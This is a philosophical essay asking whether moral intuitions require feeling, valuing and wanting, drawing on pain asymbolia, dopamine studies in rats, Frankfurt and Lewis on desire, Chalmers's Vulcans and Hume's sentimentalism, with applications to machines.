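# Do Moral Intuitions Require Feeling, Valuing and Wanting?

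## The claim, and what a moral intuition is

A moral intuition is a moral evaluation that arises without conscious inference. For example, someone might turn a corner, see guards torturing a prisoner and immediately find it wrong, without first recalling a principle about cruelty and applying it. Philosophers use such responses as evidence for and against moral theories, and psychologists study them as a product of fast, automatic thinking. One claim is that an information-processing system, whether animal, person or machine, must be able to feel, value and want before it can have moral intuitions. According to an accompanying argument, a system that starts with only sensations could develop such intuitions step by step.

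One line of code can make a machine print "torture is wrong" whenever an image label reads "torture", but few people would say the program finds anything wrong. To have the same response as the woman at the corner, a machine would need to work out from its sensors that one person is hurting another who cannot get away. It would need to evaluate what it has detected, not just look up a stored verdict, and the evaluation would need to have some later effect, for instance on whether the machine helps the guards. The dispute is over whether it would also have to feel anything.

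People who build ethical machines often set that dispute aside. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, ask only that machines behave in an ethically responsible way. They are answering critics who held that anyone who wants a moral agent that cares and has feelings will have to settle for a human being. In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had defended a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial agent can be a moral agent without inner mental states. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) contrasts their position with the opposite one, that behaviour has no moral quality unless it comes from mental states. This disagreement is about moral agency, and it doesn't settle whether moral intuitions require feeling, valuing and wanting. A machine could act well without having intuitions, as a lift with a good safety brake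 does, and it could also act badly despite having an intuition, as people do.

### The argument in stages

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system has sensations: some of its states are felt, as pain and warmth are.
2. Because of how these states feel, the system treats energy as good and damage as bad.
3. Living among others who can help or harm it, the system comes to value reciprocity, the return of help for help.
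4. The system comes to be averse to harming its kin.
5. These evaluations come to arise at once, without inference, and to cover conduct more widely. The system now has moral intuitions.

The list of five steps is a reconstruction, since no standard statement of them seems to exist. The most similar published account for machines is by the roboticist Minoru Asada. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (Asada, 2019) proposes first building a nervous system for pain into a robot. The robot then develops a mirror neuron system, a mechanism that responds in similar ways to its own states and to those it observes in others, and through it the robot may feel others' pain. Emotional contagion, empathy and compassion develop, a "proto-morality" emerges, and robots could become moral beings to whom others owe moral consideration. This account relies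 on empathy to get from pain to morality, and includes neither reciprocity nor kinship. Asada treats the central role of pain as a working hypothesis, and Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that the first two steps have no empirical evidence. Nobody has shown that a robot starts to feel pain once engineers implant the nervous system, or that it then becomes aware of anyone else's suffering.

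The philosopher Patricia Churchland gives a similar account of mammals, following Darwin, who traced morality to the social instincts. Gifford Archives' *Morality and the Mammalian Brain* (2010) summarises her view that the neural circuits an animal uses to look after itself already embody values "in the most elemental sense". In her account, evolution then adapted those circuits in mammals so that "me" came to include the animal's offspring. Her *2016 AAAS Induction* (2020) gives the example of a rat, whose brain disposes her to feed and protect her pups as she does herself. In some species this care extended further, to mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers.

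The premises above put reciprocity before kin, whereas in Churchland's account care for offspring comes first and dealings with outsiders come late. This difference need not defeat the argument, since a machine has no offspring to care for and its designers need not repeat the history of mammals. But premise 4 should not depend on premise 3, because an aversion to harming kin may have a source of its own.

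A sensation, as Premise 1 uses the word, is a felt experience. Any device with a sensor can register a signal, and even in animals, nerve endings that detect damage can make a limb pull back without any pain. Asada's group built a child-like robot head, Affetto. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* describes how sensors in its soft artificial skin distinguish a gentle touch from a painful thump, after which the robot can signal an emotion. Affetto's wince is evidence only that it responds predictably to a thump, which the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *This robotic face will wince if you hit it* (2020), distinguishes from being able to approximate an internal feeling.

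The gap matters most at premise 2. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) approaches distress through homeostasis, the regulation of internal variables such as energy within the range that keeps a system working. A Roomba vacuum cleaner restores homeostasis when it drives back to its charging station. Judged by its behaviour, the Roomba already treats energy as good, and we don't have to suppose that it feels hungry. A defender of the staged argument can either deny that the Roomba treats energy as good in the sense that matters, and must then explain what that sense is, or grant that signals can replace sensations at this step, and must then explain why they could not do so at every later step.

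### Necessity and sufficiency

The position combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The necessity claim is that nothing has moral intuitions unless it can feel, value and want. The sufficiency claim is that sensation is enough to start the process that leads to moral intuitions.

Even if the staged argument were flawless, it would not establish the necessity claim. It would show one way that sensation leads to moral intuition, but there might be another way that doesn't involve sensation. The necessity claim could also be true even if almost every creature that feels pain never got past the stage described in premise 2.

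A recent argument challenges only the necessity claim. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which full standing in a society depends on two "moral powers": having a sense of justice, and being able to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and that an AI system with no experience could in principle have both. They do not think that current systems have these powers, or that future ones will acquire them spontaneously. If they are right about what is possible in principle, the necessity claim loses some of its appeal, because a sense of justice is closely related to moral intuition. But a system might have a sense of justice by reasoning carefully from principles, and still never just find something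 wrong, as the woman at the corner does.

The sufficiency claim is vague because "enough to start" is vague. If it means that sensation alone produces the remaining steps, it is false, because a solitary creature that feels pain has nobody to reciprocate with. Some sensations would not even get a system to premise 2. Seeing a patch of blue is felt but gives no reason to act, so the starting point has to be sensation with felt valence, a positive or negative character in the experience itself. The claim becomes believable once memory, learning, company and perhaps a long history of natural selection are added, but sensation is then one ingredient among several. Churchland (2015), in *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, argues that human morality depends on four interlocking brain processes, including caring, learning local social practices, and recognising what others feel and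 intend. On this account, a creature that cares but has learned nothing about its neighbours still lacks part of what morality requires.

### Four senses of "prerequisite"

The word "prerequisite" is also ambiguous. Someone who calls feeling a prerequisite of moral intuition may mean that feeling is part of having a moral intuition, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. This constitutive sense is the most demanding. If feeling is constitutive, a system that feels nothing at a given moment has no moral intuition at that moment, regardless of its output or behavior.

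In the developmental sense of the claim, a system needs feeling to acquire moral intuitions but perhaps not to keep them. Much intuition depends on a history of learning. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them*, retell a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which an experienced nurse glances at a premature baby and decides that the child "just looked funny". The baby had mottled skin and a rounded belly, and was in the early stage of an infection that would probably have killed her. A less experienced nurse had noticed several of the signs, including lethargy and a falling temperature, but had not put them together. The experienced nurse had learned to connect such signs over many cases, by making judgments and then finding out from independent tests whether they were correct. She could not have stated a rule that reproduced her skill.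 Moral intuitions may form in a similar way, with feeling as part of the learning process.

A developmental prerequisite limits machines less than it first appears to. A copy of a mature system has whatever abilities the original had, without having had a childhood.

In the epistemic sense, a system may need feeling to understand what moral words are about. A creature that had never felt pain could learn which acts people call cruel, and sort new cases correctly, yet still not understand what is bad about cruelty, much as a person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red without knowing what red looks like. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, defends a theory that would make this requirement very strong. According to that theory, people directly observe that their own pleasure is good and their own pain is bad, and can build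 a whole ethics from these basic moral facts. A system that felt neither pleasure nor pain could not make those observations and would have to take the facts on trust.

Last comes the motivational sense, in which feeling is needed for the verdict to move the system to do anything.

Feeling can be a prerequisite for a moral intuition in one of these senses but not another, even within one person's life. A judge might feel as other people do until an illness takes her feelings away at fifty. If she is then shown a film of torture and still finds it wrong at once, feeling was a developmental prerequisite for her but not a constitutive one. If she also notices that she no longer cares whether anyone stops the torture, feeling was a motivational prerequisite too, since she still has the intuition but it no longer moves her. Someone who insists that her verdict is now just an empty habit is claiming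 that feeling is a constitutive prerequisite. He needs an argument for that claim, because the imagined facts fit both descriptions equally well.

In a simpler case, simulated agents can observe another's state without being motivated to help. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained agents to keep their own internal state in order. Some agents could only observe a partner's internal state, which is cognitive empathy. In others, the partner's state altered the agent's own, which is affective empathy. Agents helped when the states were coupled, but not when they could only observe their partner's distress, even with a full view of it. None of these agents understands a moral word, so the experiment bears on the motivational sense and hardly at all on the epistemic one. The coupling is also a functional arrangement that may involve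 no feeling.

Feeling, valuing and wanting also don't fit all four senses equally well. Valuing is almost by definition a constitutive prerequisite, because a moral intuition is an evaluation, although an evaluation that never guided a choice would be an odd sort of valuing. Wanting fits the motivational sense most naturally, and the hard disputes are mostly about feeling.

### Three accounts of moral intuition

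How hard those disputes are depends partly on how one defines a moral intuition. In the best-known psychological account, *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defines it as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgement, including an affective valence (good or bad, like or dislike), without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred a conclusion. Haidt's main example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who make love once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong. They then look for reasons, find that details of the story rule each one out, and end by saying that they know it is wrong but cannot explain why. Haidt and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding.

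Haidt built the social intuitionist model to explain it. An event triggers an intuition, which causes the judgement. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, as a search for arguments that support the judgement. The person then offers these arguments to others, and when they persuade, they do so by triggering new intuitions in the listener. Knowing how friends have judged also shifts people's intuitions, even without any argument. Haidt thinks people less often reach a verdict by force of logic, or call up a competing intuition by imagining themselves in another person's place. In support, he cites interviews about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog, in which people's affective reactions predicted their moral judgements better than their beliefs about harm did.

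Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it*, replied that some automatic judgements may come from moral reasoning that has since become automatic. If so, we can learn little from a judgement's speed about whether feeling produced it.

Haidt's definition of a moral intuition is a problem for the question of prerequisites because it requires the judgement to appear in consciousness and to carry affect. If the affect has to be felt, a system without feelings has no moral intuitions by definition, and no experiment or argument could show otherwise. In the same way, defining digestion as what happens in a stomach would mean that the sundew, a plant that dissolves flies on its leaves, does not digest. Reading "affective valence" as functional valence, a plus or minus that steers behaviour and learning, would soften the definition but leave the requirement of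 consciousness in place. Haidt also tabulates general differences between intuition and reasoning, including that intuition depends on the brain and body that house it, while reasoning could move to any rule-following organism or machine. That contrast comes from earlier theories of thinking in general, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about machines. Haidt was studying how people judge, and his definition may describe them well.

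Philosophers in the intuitionist tradition define a moral intuition without reference to feeling. Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, defines an intuition as an initial intellectual appearance. Something seems true to a person as a result of thinking about it, rather than perceiving or remembering it, and its seeming true does not depend on inference from other beliefs. His examples include that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. An appearance differs from a belief because something can still seem true to a person who rejects it. Two lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal after a person has measured them and found them equal, and a philosopher who thinks that a doctor should kill one healthy patient to save five may admit that it still seems wrong. "Abortion is wrong" is not an intuition on this account, even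 for those who believe it, because its seeming true depends on other beliefs. Other philosophers, including George Bealer, also treat intuitions as intellectual seemings.

When the woman at the corner sees the guards and thinks of what they are doing, it seems to her that this is wrong. The definition doesn't require her to be upset, but it may still require experience. Bedke, in *Moral Intuition*, notes that states of seeming arguably have a phenomenal quality of their own. If they must have it, a machine with no experiences has no intuitions in this sense, though a conscious being who never felt pleasure or displeasure could still have them. Some philosophers also tie intuitions to affect. Bedke's survey *Intuitionism in Ethics* reports Antti Kauppinen's view that moral emotions themselves present things as good or bad, as indignation presents injustice. This would explain why substantive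 moral intuitions often have an emotional tone and move people to act. Bedke also allows for a mixed view, in which the intuition that "better than" is transitive is probably not sentimental, while intuitions about the wrongness of particular acts, such as torture, are better candidates.

Moral intuition, in both the intellectual and the emotional versions, can be compared to perception. Allman and Woodward introduce the comparison with the example of torture, where one sees that the act is wrong as directly as one sees that it is happening. They reject the comparison on evidence from brain damage. People with intact vision but damage to areas that handle emotion and social understanding make different intuitive moral judgements from other people, while those with impaired vision but intact emotional processing do not. Allman and Woodward argue similarly that moral intuition is not like mathematical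 insight, since damage to emotional areas alters moral intuitions even when the areas for logic and mathematics are intact.

This refutes the view that moral intuition is literally a kind of seeing. It is much weaker against Huemer, who claims that intuition and perception are both ways for things to seem true. Memory is another, and nobody expects damage to the visual system to abolish it. The evidence does suggest that affective processing helps to produce many human intuitions. According to Allman and Woodward, this processing directs attention, lets people simulate what others feel, and supplies a motive. They add that much of it is unconscious. Unconscious processing shows that functional valence is involved, but does not yet show that anything felt is involved.

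A functional account defines a moral intuition by what it does. A system has the intuition that an act is wrong if it is disposed to judge acts of that sort wrong, quickly and without inferring the verdict from other judgements. Bedke surveys similar views. Some philosophers reduce intuitions to inclinations to believe, and some psychologists class them as outputs of fast, automatic processing. Bedke objects that such definitions admit too much. He is inclined to believe that his son will speak fluent French, but there is nothing intuitive about that belief, and hunches and blind impulses are also fast. The problem is worse for machines, because a one-line program that prints "torture is wrong" is fast too. A functional account therefore needs extra conditions. The disposition should extend to cases that nobody labelled in advance, survive a change of wording, and affect what else the system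 does. The account also needs an explanation, other than speed, of what makes the judgement a moral one.

With those repairs, the functional account suits the question better than its rivals because it allows either answer. Feeling may turn out to be the only thing that can produce such a disposition, one of several things that can, or a human peculiarity. But the phrase "without conscious inference" is too broad for a system with no consciousness. None of its inferences are conscious, so every moral verdict it reached would count as an intuition, even the last line of a forty-step proof. A better test for machines is whether the system reaches the verdict without first working through explicit steps from which the verdict follows. A program that writes out its reasons and then concludes from them is reasoning, while one that answers straight away may be having an intuition. The hidden computation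 behind the answer doesn't rule this out, since human brains do a great deal of hidden computation too.

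## Feeling, valuing and wanting, and how they come apart

A thirsty walker who reaches a stream has an unpleasantly dry throat, wants to drink, and considers drinking good. Feeling, wanting and valuing occur together so regularly that people who say a system needs all three to have moral intuitions usually speak of them as one thing. If any of them can occur without the others, these people are making three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

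Feeling includes both a sensation, such as the dryness in the walker's throat, and its felt valence, which in this case is unpleasant. Valuing is treating something as good or bad in a way that guides choice. Some philosophers add that a person values only what she would endorse on reflection. Wanting something is being in a state that moves the system to bring it about, whether or not getting it is pleasant. This last definition leaves out experience because requiring it would rule out, by definition, an unconscious system wanting anything.

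### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient with brain damage who laughed when they hurt her hand, said that it hurt, and held the hand out for more. The condition became known as pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

The most careful tests date from 1988, when Berthier and colleagues looked for patients who were alert, had no dementia or psychiatric history and perceived pain normally, but reacted to it weakly or not at all. Six people qualified. Griffith and Kind (2023) recount in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* that the team applied heat, heavy pressure, pinpricks and pinching, squeezed the patients' calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients barely flinched and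 never complained, and some laughed. The team also measured pain thresholds in three of the six. On average, these patients called a stimulus painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects. But the gap between their pain threshold and the level they could no longer tolerate was more than 600% greater than in the controls.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that these patients have pain without painfulness. If he was right, a creature could have the sensation of pain and find nothing bad in it. This is a problem for the second step of the staged argument, where a system comes to treat damage as bad because of how damage feels. Engineers who managed to give a robot pain sensations would still have to make the robot mind them.

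Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain at all. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that a prick hurt, but only after the examiner asked whether it did. She added that she didn't know what it was and that perhaps it was her heart. Two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pin hurt, even when it drew blood. Many asymbolics also have aphasia or word deafness, which makes it hard to know what they mean by "hurts".

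Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the reports are few and ambiguous but think Griffith and Kind conclude too much from this. Some asymbolics have no aphasia and do describe their experience as pain. Those who never call anything painful may have lost the ability to feel pain, in which case their doctors misdiagnosed them. Patients on morphine, who are much more common than asymbolics, also often report that the pain is still there but no longer moves them. Duval and Klein admit that these patients are "very, very high on morphine", so their reports are plentiful but may be unreliable.

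The anatomy of asymbolia is less settled than philosophers sometimes suggest. Berthier's team traced the condition to damage in and around the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the brain's surface. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, nobody has replicated that finding, and the patient it describes remained emotionally aware of pain despite damage to the insula on both sides. This casts more doubt on the insula explanation than on the existence of patients with asymbolia.

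Even if the patients do feel pain, it is unclear what they have lost. Grahek thought it was the unpleasantness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, thinks they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. The patients' response to threats supports Klein's view, because a raised fist doesn't hurt, and a fault confined to the quality of pain would not explain why they ignored it. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that five of the six did not react to verbal threats either, and that they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. On Grahek's reading, the patients have a sensation without its felt valence, while on Klein's they have feeling without valuing, because they no longer treat damage to their bodies as something bad that they should prevent.

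### Liking and wanting in rats

The psychologist Kent Berridge believed until the late 1980s that liking a reward and wanting it were the same thing. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he recalls that studies of rats changed his mind. Most neuroscientists then thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve beside their food, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. If dopamine produces pleasure, the obvious explanation is that food no longer tastes good to them.

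Berridge tested this with the faces rats make. A rat given sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks its paws, and a rat given bitter quinine gapes and shakes its head. Human babies make related faces on the day they are born. Experimenters can drip a solution into the rat's mouth, so a rat that makes no effort to get sugar can still react to it. In *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), rats that had stopped eating after a toxin destroyed their dopamine neurons made essentially the same faces as before.

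That experiment had left the rats with about 15% of their dopamine, perhaps enough for pleasure, so Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, repeated it with heavier damage. They injected 28 rats with the toxin and ten others with a harmless solution, and fed the damaged rats by tube to keep them alive. They analysed only the 12 damaged rats that refused all food for the whole 17 days, because they were testing whether liking survives when wanting has gone. Eight of these had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and three had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a nearby region that many researchers had linked to pleasure. Once a day the experimenters dripped sugar or quinine into each rat's mouth for a minute and scored its reactions from slow-motion video. The damaged rats reacted to both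 tastes as the control rats did.

Berridge and Robinson tested whether the faces were just brainstem reflexes, which would persist even if the rest of the brain had stopped enjoying anything. They paired a new, pleasant taste with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Normal rats learn from this to gape at the taste, but rats whose forebrain no longer controls the brainstem do not. The dopamine-depleted rats learned to gape as normal rats do. They also made more pleasure faces after being given diazepam, a drug that makes food more palatable to rats.

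Other researchers have found signs that dopamine does matter for liking. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that when rats drink freely, drugs that block dopamine shorten their bursts of licking, just as watering down the sugar does. This conflicts with the evidence from rats' facial reactions, so the case from rats that liking does not need dopamine depends on trusting the faces. One reason to trust them is that the rat does nothing to obtain the sugar in the facial test, so a loss of motivation should not lower its score. Evidence from people also suggests that liking does not need dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that Parkinson's patients, who also lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

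Animals can also want something more without liking it more. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat eagerly, yet they show no more pleasure at the taste and, if anything, slightly more disgust. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, experimenters made neurons in the amygdala of 16 rats sensitive to light, and switched on a laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats became attracted to the rod. In a related experiment, *Wanting what hurts*, rats climbed over a barrier to reach the rod when they could have stayed on the safe side. The second paper cautions that the rats may have wanted the rod and not the shocks, which could have hurt as much as ever.

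Berridge and Robinson put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean brain processes that need not be conscious. A rat's tongue movements show functional valence but don't establish whether the rat feels pleasure. The milkshake ratings come closer to felt valence, since the patients were describing their own enjoyment. Together the results show that making a system like energy does not make it seek energy, so an engineer who wants a robot to seek its charger has to build that in as well.

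### Wanting what one does not value

Most people have wanted something they thought worthless. The standard philosophical case is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it, and when he gives in, he feels that something other than himself made him do it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same cravings and might behave identically for years, but does not care which of his wants he acts on.

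Real addiction often resembles the first case. Robinson and Berridge describe intense urges that persist in people who sincerely want to quit, sometimes months after withdrawal has ended and when they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much. In their theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to anything associated with the drug. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines, so an addict can end up wanting a drug he neither likes nor values.

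Gary Watson gave examples of more sudden desires in *Free Agency* (1975). A mother has an urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who has just lost badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Watson argued that the mother assigns no value at all to drowning the child, rather than a small value that her love outweighs. He concluded that people have one system that motivates them and another that ranks what is worth doing, and that a person values what she would defend when she is calm and honest with herself.

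People may also value something without wanting it. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker pointed out that people in despair or deep exhaustion can still believe that something is good, such as helping a friend, but have no desire to do it. Whether they still value it depends on the definition. If valuing only requires a considered judgement, they value helping as much as they ever did, but if it has to guide choice, their valuing has lapsed or become very weak.

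These cases matter because a moral intuition often has to oppose a want. The mother's sense that drowning the child would be monstrous is useful only if it can conflict with her urge to do it. A creature that has wants but no way to evaluate them can have conflicting wants, but it can't judge one of them to be wrong.

David Lewis tried to explain that further standpoint in terms of wanting itself. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that to value something is to want to want it. He thought valuing could not be a feeling, because the feelings people have when they value things are too varied. He also thought it could not simply be a desire, since a thoughtful addict may desire his drugged daze and hate himself for it. The addict does not want to want the daze, so on Lewis's account he does not value it.

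Frankfurt had already described an apparent counterexample, a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug for a while to understand them better. He wants to want the drug but does not value it at all. Lewis can answer that valuing something requires wanting the desire for it for its own sake, whereas the doctor wants the craving as a means to helping his patients.

Watson's complaint against Frankfurt is harder for Lewis to answer. A want about a want is still only a want, and it is unclear why it should reflect the person's own standpoint if the first-order want doesn't. Someone from a strict family may be ashamed of wanting to dance and want never to want it, for no further reason, while also thinking the shame is silly. He would like to be rid of this second-order want too. Appealing to a third-order want raises the same question. Plausibly, people also want to want something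 because they already think it good, in which case Lewis has the order backwards. A toddler who treasures a blanket presumably has no wants about her wants, so on Lewis's account she does not value the blanket.

The toddler is less of a problem if there are two levels of valuing. She values the blanket in the basic sense that she treats it as something good when she makes choices. Lewis was trying to describe the kind of valuing that lets us criticise our wants, and he may have identified part of it. If he identified all of it, then valuing is a form of wanting, and the original claim has two requirements instead of three.

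### Philosophical Vulcans

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines conscious creatures who never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or any other state that feels good or bad. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see colours and have conscious thoughts. Chalmers supposes that they also value and pursue serious goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, though they feel no joy in doing so.

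A Vulcan is easily mistaken for a less extreme case. Smithies explains in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* that a Vulcan lacks more than bodily pleasure. A motorcyclist too heavily anaesthetised to feel any sensation can still be pleased that he survived his crash, but a Vulcan could not. A Vulcan also has no emotions, because fear is unpleasant and amusement is pleasant, and no felt desires, because feeling a desire for cake partly involves enjoying the thought of having it. Depressed people and Mr Spock are not Vulcans in this sense, because they still have some capacity for pleasure.

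Chalmers uses Vulcans to argue about moral status, or which beings matter morally for their own sake. Many philosophers hold that only beings with felt valence do. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, thinks Vulcans challenge that view. He sees its appeal, since a being that doesn't care emotionally whether its aims succeed may, like a supercomputer, have nothing at stake. But the longer he considers Vulcans, the less sure he is that their mental lives are worthless. He also doesn't think his opponents can easily dismiss Vulcans as impossible. They would have to show that desires and preferences cannot exist without felt valence, yet people readily speak of unconscious desires.

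Smithies tries to show something close to this. He starts from Warren Quinn's case of a man in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The man does not want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from the act or from the thought of it. Smithies argues that any desire for a thing for its own sake gives a person some reason to pursue it. The radio man has no reason to turn on radios, so he does not desire to turn them on, even though something moves him to do it. According to Smithies, he lacks a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of a radio being on. Vulcans lack every disposition of that kind, so they desire nothing for its own sake, no matter how active they are.

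The weak point is the step from "no reason" to "no pleasure". The radio example may be persuasive because turning on radios is pointless, whereas helping an injured neighbour is not. A Vulcan who helps could say that the neighbour was bleeding, which sounds like a reason whether or not the Vulcan enjoys the thought of him recovering. Smithies would answer that such a judgement only transmits reasons that must have another source, and that tracing them back ends in pleasure or displeasure. Someone who thinks that the neighbour's injury is itself a reason to help will see no need to trace it back further.

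Smithies' argument also concerns desire in a demanding sense, in which desires justify actions. In the sense defined at the start of this section, the radio man does want the radios on, so Vulcans can want things too. Smithies allows that people can consciously judge something good or bad without feeling pleasure or displeasure, but he is less sure that a being incapable of either could judge what was good for itself.

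### Wanting without consciousness

People sometimes want things without knowing it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any measurable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they were pressing the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

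All of these people were conscious, and had consciously wanted the drug before. Whether a system with no experience at all can want anything depends on what a desire is. Robert Stalnaker defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition does not require experience, but it seems to leave out some desires. Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", rooted creatures who care intensely about the weather and have no disposition to do anything about it.

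Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) offers a theory that can include them. To desire something, on this theory, is to have a brain or other system that treats representations of it as a reward, meaning a signal that drives a certain kind of learning. Action and pleasure are usual effects of desire, not part of what it is. The radio man would have a genuine desire if a radio's coming on reinforced whatever he had just done. Schroeder identified the human reward signal with the release of dopamine. That fits awkwardly with the finding that rats with almost no dopamine left could still learn to dislike a taste, though he could reply that learning to avoid a taste is a different kind of learning. The general theory doesn't depend on dopamine, and under it an unconscious machine could have desires, perhaps including one whose reward depended on its energy level.

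Some philosophers think a system without consciousness can't really want anything, because agency requires consciousness. One argument for their view borrows from John Searle, who held that a physical process runs a program only relative to someone who interprets it that way. With a contrived enough interpretation, he said, the molecules in a wall are running a word processor. A machine would then have goals only relative to the people interpreting it. But someone has to make up the interpretation of the wall after each movement of the molecules, and it can't be used to predict the next one. A chess program keeps defending its king whatever its opponent tries, and a visitor who had never seen chess could watch enough games to discover what the program was steering towards, a pattern that was there before the visitor looked.

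Luke Roelofs (2023) gives a different argument, that only conscious states can motivate in the way that having interests requires. Shepherd replies by imagining a Vulcan with its consciousness removed and its plans, values and reasoning intact. This Vulcan doesn't claim to feel anything, so it isn't deluded about itself, and Shepherd can find no good reason to say that only the conscious Vulcan is motivated in the relevant way. He adds that humans have unconscious beliefs and intentions that support inferences and adjust what they do. This is good evidence that a state can play its part in an agent without being conscious, though in every such human case the agent also has conscious states.

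| What comes apart | Case | Observed or imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Pain from its badness, or from caring about it | Pain asymbolia; pain under morphine | Observed, but Griffith and Kind dispute that asymbolics feel pain |
| Liking without wanting | Dopamine-depleted rats; apathetic Parkinson's patients | Observed; in the rats, "liking" means facial reactions |
| Wanting without liking | Rats under brain stimulation; some people with addiction | Observed |
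| Wanting without valuing | The unwilling addict; the mother at the bath | Philosophers' examples, with close counterparts in real addiction |
| Judging something good without wanting it | Despair and exhaustion | Familiar from people's own accounts; whether it counts as valuing depends on the definition |
| Wanting without awareness of it | Drug users working for doses they call placebo | Observed, in people who are otherwise conscious |
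| Caring without any disposition to act | Weather Watchers | Imagined |
| Consciousness and goals without felt valence | Vulcans | Imagined |
| Wanting with no consciousness at all | A Vulcan with its consciousness removed; a chess program | The first is imagined; the program's behaviour is observed, but whether it wants anything is in dispute |

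## Whether moral judgement requires feeling: the philosophical arguments

If a system can want things without feeling anything, evidence that moral judgement involves wanting does not show that it involves feeling. Philosophers who think feeling is necessary have three main arguments. The first starts from the power of moral judgements to motivate people, the second from what a moral judgement consists of, and the third from what it takes to understand suffering. Most who accept these arguments are sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgement depends on emotion or feeling. Their usual opponents are rationalists, who hold that it can rest on reason alone. Both sides write about moral judgements in general, of which intuitions are the immediate ones. If every moral judgement requires feeling, so does every moral intuition. But intuitions might require feeling even if some calm, reasoned judgements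 do not.

### The argument from motivation

David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), argued roughly as follows.

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.
4. The only other thing they could come from is sentiment, so they come at least partly from sentiment.

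Hume supports premise 1 with observations from ordinary life. People hold back from some acts because they think them unjust, and nobody would take such trouble to teach morality if it had no effect. Premise 2 rests on his view that reason either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or works out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he has debts to pay and goods to buy, and the total would not matter to him otherwise. Someone who wants a fruit stops wanting it when a friend convinces him that it tastes bad. Reason has corrected his belief about the fruit, but according to Hume the desire came from the prospect of pleasure.

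Hume has separate arguments for thinking that sentiment fills the gap. If we examine a wilful murder, he says, we find motives, intentions and thoughts, but we never find the vice until we look into ourselves and notice our disapproval. He also describes a sapling that grows up beneath its parent oak and eventually kills it. The sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody condemns the sapling. Hume concludes that we do not discover the wrongness of parricide by comparing relations. He expects the reply that the sapling has no will, and answers that a will only causes the killing and leaves the relations the same. This answer is not very convincing, because the murderer knows who his victim is and the sapling knows nothing, and reason can discover that difference. Hume's argument from motivation doesn't depend on the oak example, however.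 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that scholars still dispute what he meant by his main theses.

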